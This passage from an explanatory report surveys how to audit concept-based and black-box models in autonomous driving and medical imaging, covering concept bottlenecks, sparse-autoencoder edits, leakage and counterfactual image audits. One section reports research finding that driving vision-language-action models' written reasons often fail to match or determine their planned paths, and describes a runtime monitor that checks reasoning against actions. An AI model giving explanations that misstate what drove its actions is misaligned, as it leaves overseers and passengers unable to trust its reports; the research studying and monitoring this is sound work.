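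CW-Net identified the right concept in 91% of cases for one pair of concepts and 98% for the other. Yet the concepts that applied accounted for only 50% of the measured effect on the controls, as expected if the effect were spread at random over all four concepts. In a simple car-racing game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", the model was 90% accurate, but the concept that applied accounted for 33% of the effect, again no better than chance.

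Someone who looked at the active concept in the racing game would have learned almost nothing about what was moving the wheel. Part of this mismatch could be harmless, since a rising value for "left" just before a bend could sensibly affect the steering while the label is still "straight". But that can hardly explain a result at the level of chance.

Rountree and colleagues also built an alternative in which a fully absent concept adds nothing to the output and training penalises effects from the wrong concepts. The concepts that applied accounted for 94.5% of the effect in the flight simulator and 89.8% in the racing game. The new model copied the expert about as well as CW-Net did in the simulator, but its error in the game was far larger (0.0419 against CW-Net's 0.0015), although both models got round the track.

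Another of their results is directly relevant to the road planner. When they made 10% of the concept labels wrong in the flight simulator, the share carried by the right concepts fell from 97% to 72%, but concept accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop.

The figure for Motional's planner can't be inferred from results on a flight simulator and a game, because the planner has different inputs, concepts and training data. But the method works for any model that computes its output from concept values, so Motional could apply it to its own planner. Until someone does, the safest reading of "causally faithful" is that the concept values determine the planner's choice of path. We don't yet know whether the concept names shown on the screen explain that choice.

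### Finding concepts inside an end-to-end model and switching them off

Unlike CW-Net, the method Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) use in *Driving the Wrong Way* starts without labelled scenes or a list of concepts. They studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPAD, which score a set of candidate paths using camera images and the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. They kept both models' weights fixed and looked for concepts in the internal values just before the scoring stage.

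Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the internal values as a combination of features and reconstructs the original values from them. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, which makes each one more likely to represent something distinct. For GTRS, they chose a version with 256 features, of which at most 64 are active for any path.

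People then have to work out what the features mean. The researchers looked at the scenes that activated each feature most strongly, grouped features that tended to be active together, and used heat maps to see which parts of the image mattered. Some groups were easy to name, such as "car ahead" or "straight road", but others were not, and the researchers do not think anyone could name every feature.

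They also tested the features' effects by replacing a feature's value with its average and recording how the scores changed. GTRS suits this test because it predicts separate scores for things such as collisions, progress, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Features for a car ahead affected all of these, including the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at red lights and the model learned to treat a car ahead as a sign of one. A planner that relied on this link might misjudge a red light with no queue. In iPAD, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, which suggests that the model had learned not to use that camera.

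The researchers then edited GTRS without retraining it. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and two other features were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and ran the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

| Measure (higher is better) | With autoencoder, before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
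| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited model should be compared with the original, which scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the net gain is about 0.07 rather than 0.10. Even without an edit, inserting a larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552, and inserting a smaller one lowered it to 0.418. The edited model scored higher than all of these, but some of its advantage might disappear with another autoencoder.

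After the edit, the car chose risky, fast paths less often and made less progress. That may be a good trade-off, but an engineer could perhaps get a similar one without looking inside the network, by giving progress less weight in the final score.

The researchers also chose the three features for their effect on the scores, not because they recognised a dangerous concept in them. This is useful for debugging, but if an investigator asked what had been removed from the car, the company could give only feature numbers and a list of effects. The finding about the traffic-light score may be more useful for a safety argument, because an engineer can understand the suspected fault and test for it.

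If the developer leaves the autoencoder in the car, the path scores depend on its features just as CW-Net's rewards depend on its concepts. If the developer removes it after the analysis, the features describe only an approximation of the network that drives the car. The approximation was very close by the usual measures, but the driving score shifted when the researchers inserted the autoencoder.

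### Readable outputs alongside the path

A developer willing to retrain the network can have it produce readable output alongside the path. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey the options. A common one is to add tasks such as labelling each part of the image as road, vehicle or pedestrian, or estimating distances. These tasks use the same earlier layers as path planning, so training on them probably helps the network represent the scene properly. But the planner does not have to use the labels, so the network could label a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them.

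Other designs compute the output from a part that people can read. Some networks receive a map-like view of the scene from above instead of raw images. A person can check that input, but not what the network does with it. Others predict a penalty for each place the car could be over the next few seconds and choose the candidate path with the lowest total. An engineer can see that the planner gave the left lane a high penalty, but not whether this was because of an oncoming lorry or a shadow.

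Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add a training penalty that pushes different internal features to respond to different, small regions of the camera image. In the driving simulator CARLA, their model used a single camera, yet it committed fewer infractions than leading competitors and completed more of its routes. The regions it responded to also matched relevant parts of the scene better than those of the model it was built on. The features feed into the steering, so they are part of the real calculation. But like a heat map, they show only where in the image the network's evidence came from. The driving may also have improved because the features are more varied, rather than because people can interpret them.

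Researchers have also applied concept bottlenecks to video to predict a human driver's next manoeuvre and give reasons for it. Such a model could help a car warn its driver before a dangerous lane change. Its concepts explain a prediction about a person, but they don't explain how an automated planner chooses its path.

### Driving models that give reasons in words

Vision-language-action models, which combine a language model with a planner, give the most readable output because they write sentences. They take in camera images, generate text such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then produce a path. A passenger can understand the text without any training, and nobody has to define a list of concepts in advance.

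In some of these models the planner never receives the text, so the text cannot have influenced the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, excluded one model for that reason. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo (R1 and 1.5), in which the reasoning can reach the planner.

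The researchers kept the camera images the same, changed the model's written reasoning and had it plan again. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, reversed its decision, or inserted a decision from another scene. Any rewording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then expressed the remaining change in the path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking out the cameras.

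For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by about 16% of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning moved the path by only about 3%. Reversing ORION's written decision changed the path no more than a paraphrase did.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more to meaning. Changing the decision in the text moved its path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, but deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. It seems that a false reason can pull this model off course, while its usual reasons add little to what it gets from the images. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to one kind of changed decision and weakly to the other two.

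A low percentage is not necessarily a fault, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change and few edits to a sentence should matter as much. If the cameras show a pedestrian, the car also shouldn't act on a sentence that reads "the road is clear". But this makes the sentence less useful to an investigator, because the car might have taken the same path whatever the sentence was.

The researchers also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths, using only scenes where the text committed to going left or right.

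| Model and data set | Scenes where the path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss. Some of the mismatches may arise because the researchers measured direction by the side on which the path ended. Alpamayo's reasons often concern small movements, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. On a road that bends left, a car could nudge right and still end up to the left of its original heading. Measuring direction relative to the lane would test these models more fairly.

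AutoVLA's words nearly always matched its path, yet changing their meaning hardly affected the path. The words and the path probably both follow from the same information, such as the driving instruction that the model receives. If so, the words would reliably describe where the car is going but poorly explain why. An auditor who checked only whether the words matched the path would have rated AutoVLA the most faithful of the models, while one who checked only whether editing the words changed the path would have chosen Alpamayo-1.5.

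In another experiment, the researchers erased from the images an object the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the stated reasons depended on the scene. The planned path did not always change to match the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text switched from nudging right to nudging left, but its planned path stayed almost the same.

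Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why better driving scores do not show that a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its decision. Generating text might help a model plan simply by giving it more computation, even if the text were wrong. When people evaluated the reasoning of a leading driving model, the quality of that reasoning was only inconsistently related to improvements in the path. Gammelli and Pavone then trained a planner for faithfulness as well as driving. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method of aligning reasons with actions and by 18% over training on path error, while driving performance remained competitive. The 4% gain is more relevant to developers who already train reasons and actions to agree.

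A company could also check for agreement while the car is moving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the stated reasoning with the planned path. This is difficult because the reasoning describes actions, such as yielding to a cyclist, while the path is a list of coordinates, so the monitor has to work out which paths would count as yielding in that particular place. If it succeeds, it could catch cases where the stated decision is to stop but the planned path continues. AutoVLA would pass such a check most of the time, but its passengers would still not know what had determined the path.

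## Auditing a medical model through clinical findings

Clinicians already record findings in a standard form, so developers of medical models often don't need to invent a list of concepts. Radiologists, for example, describe a breast lump by its shape, margin and orientation. If a model computes its output from such findings, an auditor can compare each predicted finding with the scan. If the model is a black box, the auditor can alter the images until the output changes and ask clinicians which findings the alterations changed.

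### A tissue map between the eye scan and the referral

An early system of the readable type uses three-dimensional scans of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to recommend how urgently a patient should see a specialist. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, split the task between two networks. The first labels each point in the scan as one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second receives only this tissue map and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation.

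To train the mapping network, the team outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans, marking only about 3 of the 128 slices in each. They then trained the referral network on the maps of 14,884 scans with known outcomes.

The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients and used later medical records to work out the correct referral for each. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Of eight experts who saw only the scans, the best two were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. When the experts also had the patient's notes and a photograph of the retina, five came close to the system. A network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so the readable map did not reduce accuracy here.

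When the researchers tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate on 116 patients was 46.6%. The maps showed that the errors arose because the network had mistaken unfamiliar-looking tissue for extra layers of retina. The system runs five copies of the mapping network, and their maps of the same scan differed widely, which could have warned a clinician even without a known diagnosis. The researchers outlined tissues in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the mapping network, leaving the referral network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. For a third type of scanner, six extra scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

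An engineer could also have retrained an end-to-end network, but would probably have needed known referral outcomes for scans from the new machine. With the two-part design, outlining the tissue in the scans was enough.

A clinician can check the tissue map but not how the referral network turns the map into a recommendation, because that network is a deep neural network too. The evidence also comes from a single organisation, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, although the scans came from 32 of its sites.

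### What a corrected finding is worth in a knee X-ray

Koh and colleagues trained their knee model on 36,369 X-rays in which radiologists had recorded ten findings. The model predicts the arthritis grade on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error (the root-mean-square error) was 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. With sequential training, it matched the ordinary network using about a quarter of the training data.

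The researchers then simulated a radiologist correcting the model. For each X-ray, software replaced the predicted findings with the recorded ones, always in the same order. Correcting two findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

This gain may not carry over to other diagnoses. Radiologists assign the arthritis grade from these same findings, so each correction gives the model part of the answer, whereas a biopsy result depends less directly on what a radiologist sees. Most of the recorded findings also came from one radiologist rather than a consensus, so a "correct" value is often that radiologist's judgment.

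### Ultrasound models for appendicitis and breast lumps

An ultrasound examination produces several images, and a finding may be visible in only some of them. In *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023) used 1,709 images of 579 children from one German hospital, with 1 to 15 images per child. Their model combines information from all of a child's images, predicts the findings, and then predicts the diagnosis. It reached an AUC of 0.80, about the same as comparable black-box models.

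The stored images contained markers and distance measurements that clinicians had drawn on the screen. To keep the model from relying on these as shortcuts, the researchers used another network to erase them and fill in the gaps.

The AUC makes the diagnoses look more certain than they are. A laboratory examined the appendix of each child who had surgery. The researchers counted the other 345 children as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and the child scored at least 4 on one of two clinical checklists. The width is an ultrasound measurement, so for most of the children the model predicted a label that depended partly on the kind of finding it was using.

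Radiologists describe breast lumps using a shared vocabulary called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024) describes a model that finds a lump, predicts its BI-RADS properties and uses them to predict cancer. The developers reduced each property to two values. For example, an oval shape, a position parallel to the skin and a well-defined margin count as benign signs, and any other shape, position or margin counts as a sign of cancer. This makes the findings easy to check and correct, but it gives a slightly blurred margin the same value as a spiky one, which a radiologist may find much more worrying.

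### Clinical concept models in 2026

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) introduces IBUS, which has the broadest data of the recent models. Its developers collected ultrasound images and BI-RADS descriptions for 9,941 people from 20 data sets and several medical centres. They found that the lesion's margin influenced the diagnosis more than any other property. IBUS uses the BI-RADS properties during training, but this does not guarantee that the diagnosis depends on them, so an auditor would still have to test whether it does.

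*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) studies lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. It uses the internal values of two large networks already trained on CT scans to predict properties that radiologists had defined. The resulting models predicted cancer about as well on patients from an outside group, but no better than a prediction from the nodule's size alone. A doctor might read the list of properties and not realise that size had largely decided the result. The predicted properties also matched the radiologists' descriptions only modestly, though the match looked much better when the researchers measured it on the training data.

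Corrections also help some tasks far more than others. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) trained models with findings labelled for only 10% of the images, then corrected every wrong finding. The AUC rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The large gain for nodules may have the same cause as the gain for knees, since the cancer labels in that collection are mostly radiologists' own ratings. In practice the gains would probably be smaller, because the experiment assumed someone knew which findings were wrong.

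Other models are at an earlier stage. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) links 11 findings to six diagnoses through a table that one radiologist drew up. The developers have not yet tested the model on data from elsewhere or asked radiologists to judge its explanations.

These results are reasonable evidence that a medical model can use clinical findings without losing much accuracy, but weaker evidence that those findings contribute much to the diagnosis.

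### Finding out what a skin classifier responds to

Many medical models have no layer of findings to inspect. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues developed a way to audit such models from outside. A journal published the paper as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). The researchers studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The other three were the academic model ModelDerm and reconstructions of two well-known research models, DeepDerm and SIIM-ISIC.

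The team began with heat maps. Three different methods showed little more than that a classifier might be looking at the mole. That is a serious limitation in dermatology, where colour, texture and pattern often overlap in the same place. The researchers therefore altered the images instead:

1. They trained an image generator for each classifier to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's output changed. The new image had to look realistic and stay close to the original.
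2. From each original they made two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
3. They discarded pairs that did not produce those outputs or that contained visible drawing errors.
4. Two dermatologists examined each remaining pair separately. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences between the two.
5. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and which way it pushed the classifier.

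The dermatologists did not know which version the classifier had called malignant, which mattered because they had also co-authored the study. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words, and the team then turned their answers into a standard list. The dermatologists could still add new terms, so the audit could find differences that were not on the list.

A generator can mislead an auditor by changing a feature that tends to accompany melanoma but that the classifier does not use. To check for this, the researchers added a red dot to every melanoma image in a generator's training data but not to the classifier's training images, so the classifier could not have learned to associate the dot with melanoma. An older version of the method still changed the dot, but the improved version did not.

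The audit found a mixture of sensible and doubtful influences:

| Difference between the images | Usual effect on the classifiers | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on magnified images | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Towards malignant | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Towards benign in magnified images, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary photographs | No |
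| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs | No |

ModelDerm had never trained on the magnified images that dermatologists take with a dermatoscope, which may explain its odd response to darker moles. All five classifiers performed poorly on 282 images from Stanford clinics. None of them had trained on these images, which included more varied skin tones and rarer conditions.

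The finding about darker surrounding skin is the most worrying, because it could mean that a classifier overestimates the risk for people with dark skin. But the generator may have changed the lighting rather than the skin tone, and the audit could not separate the two. A classifier that relies on either could harm patients with dark skin, since camera makers have often designed their products to reproduce light skin well.

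The researchers could test the effect of pinkness directly, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 magnified images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the audit had indicated. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. No comparable method could add or remove only an unusual pigment pattern, so the evidence for most of the other influences is less direct.

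Scanoma agreed most often with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. An auditor who judged classifiers by whether their reasons resembled a doctor's could therefore have preferred a less accurate one.

The counts also do not measure how strongly a difference affected the classifier's output. The dermatologists may have noted a difference in many pairs because it was easy to see or easy for the generator to draw. A subtle change could affect the classifier strongly and go unnoticed.

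An auditor needs the complete model, because the generator has to learn from the classifier's internal calculations. The researchers extracted the networks from the two apps' installation files, but several other developers refused to share theirs. The team could obtain only the 2018 version of ModelDerm, not the later version that European authorities had approved. The work is also slow. Training one generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor, and the dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs. At that rate, the 960 pairs in the main analysis would take each of them 24 hours.

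In Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, suggests using the method in radiology and ophthalmology. Other researchers have built related tools. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one that adds signs of disease to a healthy retinal image, or removes them from a diseased one, until a classifier's output changes. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a similar tool for microscope slides of tumours. Experts judged the altered retinal images realistic, but a realistic image can still contain changes that don't affect the classifier's output, so an auditor would also want something like the red-dot test.

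### How to carry out an audit

An auditor can combine the two approaches in one procedure:

1. Choose the findings from a clinical standard, such as BI-RADS, before looking at the model's results. Define each one in writing and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
2. Ask at least two experts to label the same images separately, and measure how well they agree on each finding.
3. Compare the model's findings with the experts' labels for each hospital, scanner and patient group.
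4. Replace wrong findings with the right ones and record how the output changes. For a black box, alter the images instead.
5. Record every disagreement between the experts, and between the experts and the model. Also record cases in which every finding is right but the diagnosis is wrong.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) offers a good example of how to do the labelling. A breast radiologist and a sonographer separately described six properties of each lump in a public collection. They were not shown the diagnosis or the model's predictions, since either could have influenced their descriptions. A more experienced reader settled their disagreements.

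The auditor should not measure agreement by a simple percentage, because experts can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two radiologists each report a rare finding in 5% of scans and agree on 92% of all scans. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so κ is only 0.16. The two report the finding together in only 1% of scans. If an auditor finds agreement this poor, the experts need a clearer definition before anyone can use the finding to judge a model.

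Results for each hospital matter because an average can hide large differences. When Lai and colleagues trained and tested models on images from the same source, one training method gave an AUC of 0.965 for a private hospital collection but 0.869 and 0.714 for two public ones. The models predicted the findings poorly. A high AUC combined with poor predictions of the findings should make an auditor suspect leakage, especially because these models pass several numbers per finding to the label predictor.

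Recall estimates are imprecise for small groups of patients. If 20 patients with dark skin have a certain finding and the model detects it in 18 of them, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 97%. The auditor should report that range and, if the finding is important, collect more cases.

### One patient's case

The following case is invented. A woman has a breast lump, and a concept bottleneck model estimates her risk of cancer from four findings. Her hospital offers a biopsy if the risk is above 2%. The model calculates a score:

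s = −5.5 + 1.2 × shape + 0.9 × orientation + 2.5 × margin + 0.6 × shadow

The model then converts the score s into a risk, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Two radiologists examine the same scan without seeing the model's results, and the auditor enters each radiologist's findings into the model.

| Finding | Model's probability | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
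| Not parallel to the skin | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poorly defined margin | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shadow behind the lump | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **−4.25** | **−2.4** | **−4.9** |
| **Risk of cancer** | **1.4%** | **8.3%** | **0.7%** |

The model would not recommend a biopsy. It would recommend one if given the first radiologist's findings, but not the second's. This difference comes entirely from how the two radiologists assessed the margin, so a third, more experienced reader re-examines the scan and decides that the margin is poorly defined.

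The auditor records that the model and one of the two radiologists missed the margin. If this happens often, the hospital could have a second person check the margin whenever that finding would change the decision. Retraining the model may not help much until the radiologists agree on what a poorly defined margin looks like.

A biopsy may still show that the lump is harmless. That would not prove the correction wrong, since a risk of 8.3% means most such patients do not have cancer. The auditor has to judge corrections over many patients, and some corrections will make the predictions worse even when the findings are right.

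### When the findings are unreliable or incomplete

Experts often disagree even when they have good information. The eight experts in the eye-scan study agreed on only 63.5% of cases when they had the scans, photographs and notes. De Fauw and colleagues used these experts' majority vote as the correct answer when testing how well the system recognised individual diseases. They point out that this favoured the experts over the system, because each expert's own vote had helped decide the correct answer.

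If a data set contains only one expert's labels, an auditor cannot tell whether the model has made a mistake or the expert has an unusual opinion. The model may also learn that expert's habits and then appear inaccurate at a hospital whose radiologists use the same words differently. A final label from a senior reader gives developers a single answer to train on, but the auditor should also keep the experts' original answers, because the final label does not show whether they disagreed.

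Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten data sets that researchers use most often for concept models. Five are medical, and four of these include findings that depend on subjective judgement. For the fifth, the knee collection, they could not check whether the recorded findings contained errors.

Many labels come from reports that radiologists wrote for other doctors. A report on a suspected broken rib may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. If a developer treats every unmentioned finding as absent, the model learns to miss findings that radiologists considered unimportant at the time. An audit that uses labels from the same kind of report would count these omissions as correct.

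Reports from different hospitals also use different categories. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) matched the labels in three collections of chest X-rays before comparing them. One collection has separate labels for a mass and a nodule, another combines them, and the third has "lung lesion", so the researchers merged these into one finding. They dropped hernia because only one collection had a label for it. Only eight of the remaining twelve findings were labelled in all three collections. An auditor who compares hospitals this way can check only the findings they have in common, and could miss a model getting worse at recognising one of the others.

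Some useful information is missing from the list of findings. The BI-RADS properties of a lump do not include the density of the surrounding breast tissue, which is a strong risk factor for cancer. The eye-scan system's tissue map allows only one label at each point, so it could not show inflammation within a tissue that already has a label. Other signals may have no clinical name, and the dermatologists in the skin study could report only differences they noticed and could describe.

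Developers can let a model use information beyond the named findings. Marcinkevičs and colleagues built a version of their appendicitis model that also learns other features from the images. During training, a penalty pushes these features to be statistically independent of the findings, so that they do not counteract a doctor's corrections.

Such features might represent a real sign of disease that doctors have not named, or only the brand of scanner. An auditor cannot tell which from good accuracy at one hospital. The auditor could instead treat this part of the model as a black box, altering the images until the diagnosis changes while holding the named findings fixed, and then asking clinicians what is different.

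## Testing whether the concepts really determine the output

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from its concept values alone, but those values may not represent the concepts they are named after. A value can carry extra information about the output, represent another of the model's concepts, or respond to the wrong part of the image. Correcting a concept may then make the output worse. A model can have any of these faults and still score well on both concept accuracy and output accuracy, so an auditor needs a separate test for each fault.

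### Leakage in a chest X-ray model

Suppose a model diagnoses a lung disease from chest X-rays, and one of its concepts is "opacity present", meaning that the lung has a cloudy patch. Two hospitals send equal numbers of patients who really have an opacity. The disease is much more common at hospital B, and the concept predictor has learned to detect some difference between the hospitals' scanners.

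| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the concept | 1 | 1 |
| Model's value | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Model's value after rounding | 1 | 1 |
| Patients with the disease | 20% | 80% |

The concept prediction is correct for every patient. But a label predictor that receives the soft values can learn to answer "healthy" at 0.55 and "diseased" at 0.95, which is correct for 80% of the patients. With rounded values, it receives a 1 for every patient and can't exceed 50% accuracy. The extra 30 percentage points come from recognising the hospital. A radiologist who reads "opacity: 95%" would reasonably think the number means that the cloudy patch is easy to see.

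Leakage also undermines corrections. If a radiologist confirms the opacities at hospital A by setting their values to 1, the label predictor treats these patients like those at hospital B and predicts disease. Its accuracy at hospital A falls from 80% to 20%, even though the radiologist's entries are correct.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the model's concept values ĉ give about the output y beyond what the true concepts c already give:

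I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In the example, half of all patients with an opacity have the disease, so knowing the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Also knowing the model's soft value, which separates patients with a 20% risk from those with an 80% risk, reduces this to 0.72 bits. The leakage is therefore 0.28 bits with soft values and zero with rounded ones.

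To estimate leakage in a real model, an auditor trains two classifiers to predict the output, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the model's values for them. The estimate is how much lower the second classifier's log loss is on new data. Log loss penalises a classifier for giving the right answer a low probability. Makonnen and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, and the estimates generally fell as they reduced it. A few estimates were negative, though true leakage can't be, so a small positive estimate could also be noise.

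The formula can count medically useful information as leakage. For example, the model might give 0.55 to faint opacities, and these might be less dangerous. The concept's definition allows only "present" or "absent", so any information about severity counts as leakage. The best repair is then probably a more detailed concept.

A high estimate shows that the values contain extra information, but the label predictor may not use it. An auditor can check whether it does by rounding the model's own concept predictions, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with the robot pictures. They saw a similar fall in accuracy on two real data sets. The test takes minutes and needs no concept labels. However, rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present, so a fall in accuracy is only a reason to investigate.

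Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also measure how much each concept's value reveals about the other concepts. They trained models on a toy task whose output is 1 if either of two concepts is present. When training gave little weight to concept accuracy, the first concept's values followed the output more closely than they followed the concept itself. An auditor can check for this by plotting the model's values for one concept across images that share the same true value for it. If the plotted values separate according to the output, the concept leaks.

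The causes they list include weak concept training, an incomplete concept list and a label predictor of the wrong form. Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts records, so the model can make better recommendations by encoding clues about spread in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade may also change the encoded information about spread.

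### Why ordinary training lets information through

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a concept's internal representation for containing everything needed to predict the concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, the representation could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. The title overstates the problem a little, since the label predictor does have to work from the concept representations, but the design does not limit how much they contain.

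To measure the effect, the researchers left some properties off the concept lists. In one set of simple 3D scenes, for example, the task was to name an object's shape, and the list omitted the colours of the floor and wall. They then calculated how much the model's representations reduced uncertainty about the unlisted properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

| Data set | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model | Repaired model, strictest setting |
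|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (3D objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D (3D scenes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The bottleneck models even kept information that was useless for the task. In Shapes3D, the information they kept reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by about a fifth.

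The repair adds a penalty that pulls each concept's value towards one fixed number when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the hospital example, it would push 0.55 and 0.95 closer together. With this penalty, corrections worked better on the birds and the small photographs. In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. The strictest setting also reduced accuracy, by about 4 percentage points on the birds and far more on the 3D objects. On CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any leakage, so developers need to measure leakage again after the repair.

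Some recent designs, which use a fixed image network followed by a linear concept predictor and a linear label predictor, have a simpler flaw. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the model can do anything a linear classifier could do without them. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept names in such models with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a test with 100 kinds of object.

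A useful test for any model whose concepts were written by a language model or labelled by a vision-language model is to retrain it with an absurd concept list. If accuracy hardly changes, the original accuracy is no evidence that the original concepts matter. Tapli and colleagues prevent the model's two halves from collapsing into one linear step by putting a non-linear step inside the concept predictor. This can't prevent leakage in general, because non-linear concept predictors leak too.

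### Reasoning shortcuts on the road

Rounding the values does not help if a concept has the wrong meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a car that follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that learns the two concepts mainly from whether the car should stop does not have to tell them apart, because either one means stopping. Suppose it swaps them completely and is then installed in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. The ambulance could then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

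| Scene | Model reports | Under the ordinary rule | In an ambulance during an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green light | Red light | Stops correctly | Drives towards the pedestrian |
| Red light, no pedestrian | Pedestrian | Stops correctly | Waits unnecessarily |

This is a reasoning shortcut, because the model gives correct outputs using concepts whose learned meanings differ from their names. The explanation is faithful to the model but misdescribes the scene, as with the traffic sign's false red border, so testing only for faithfulness would not find the fault.

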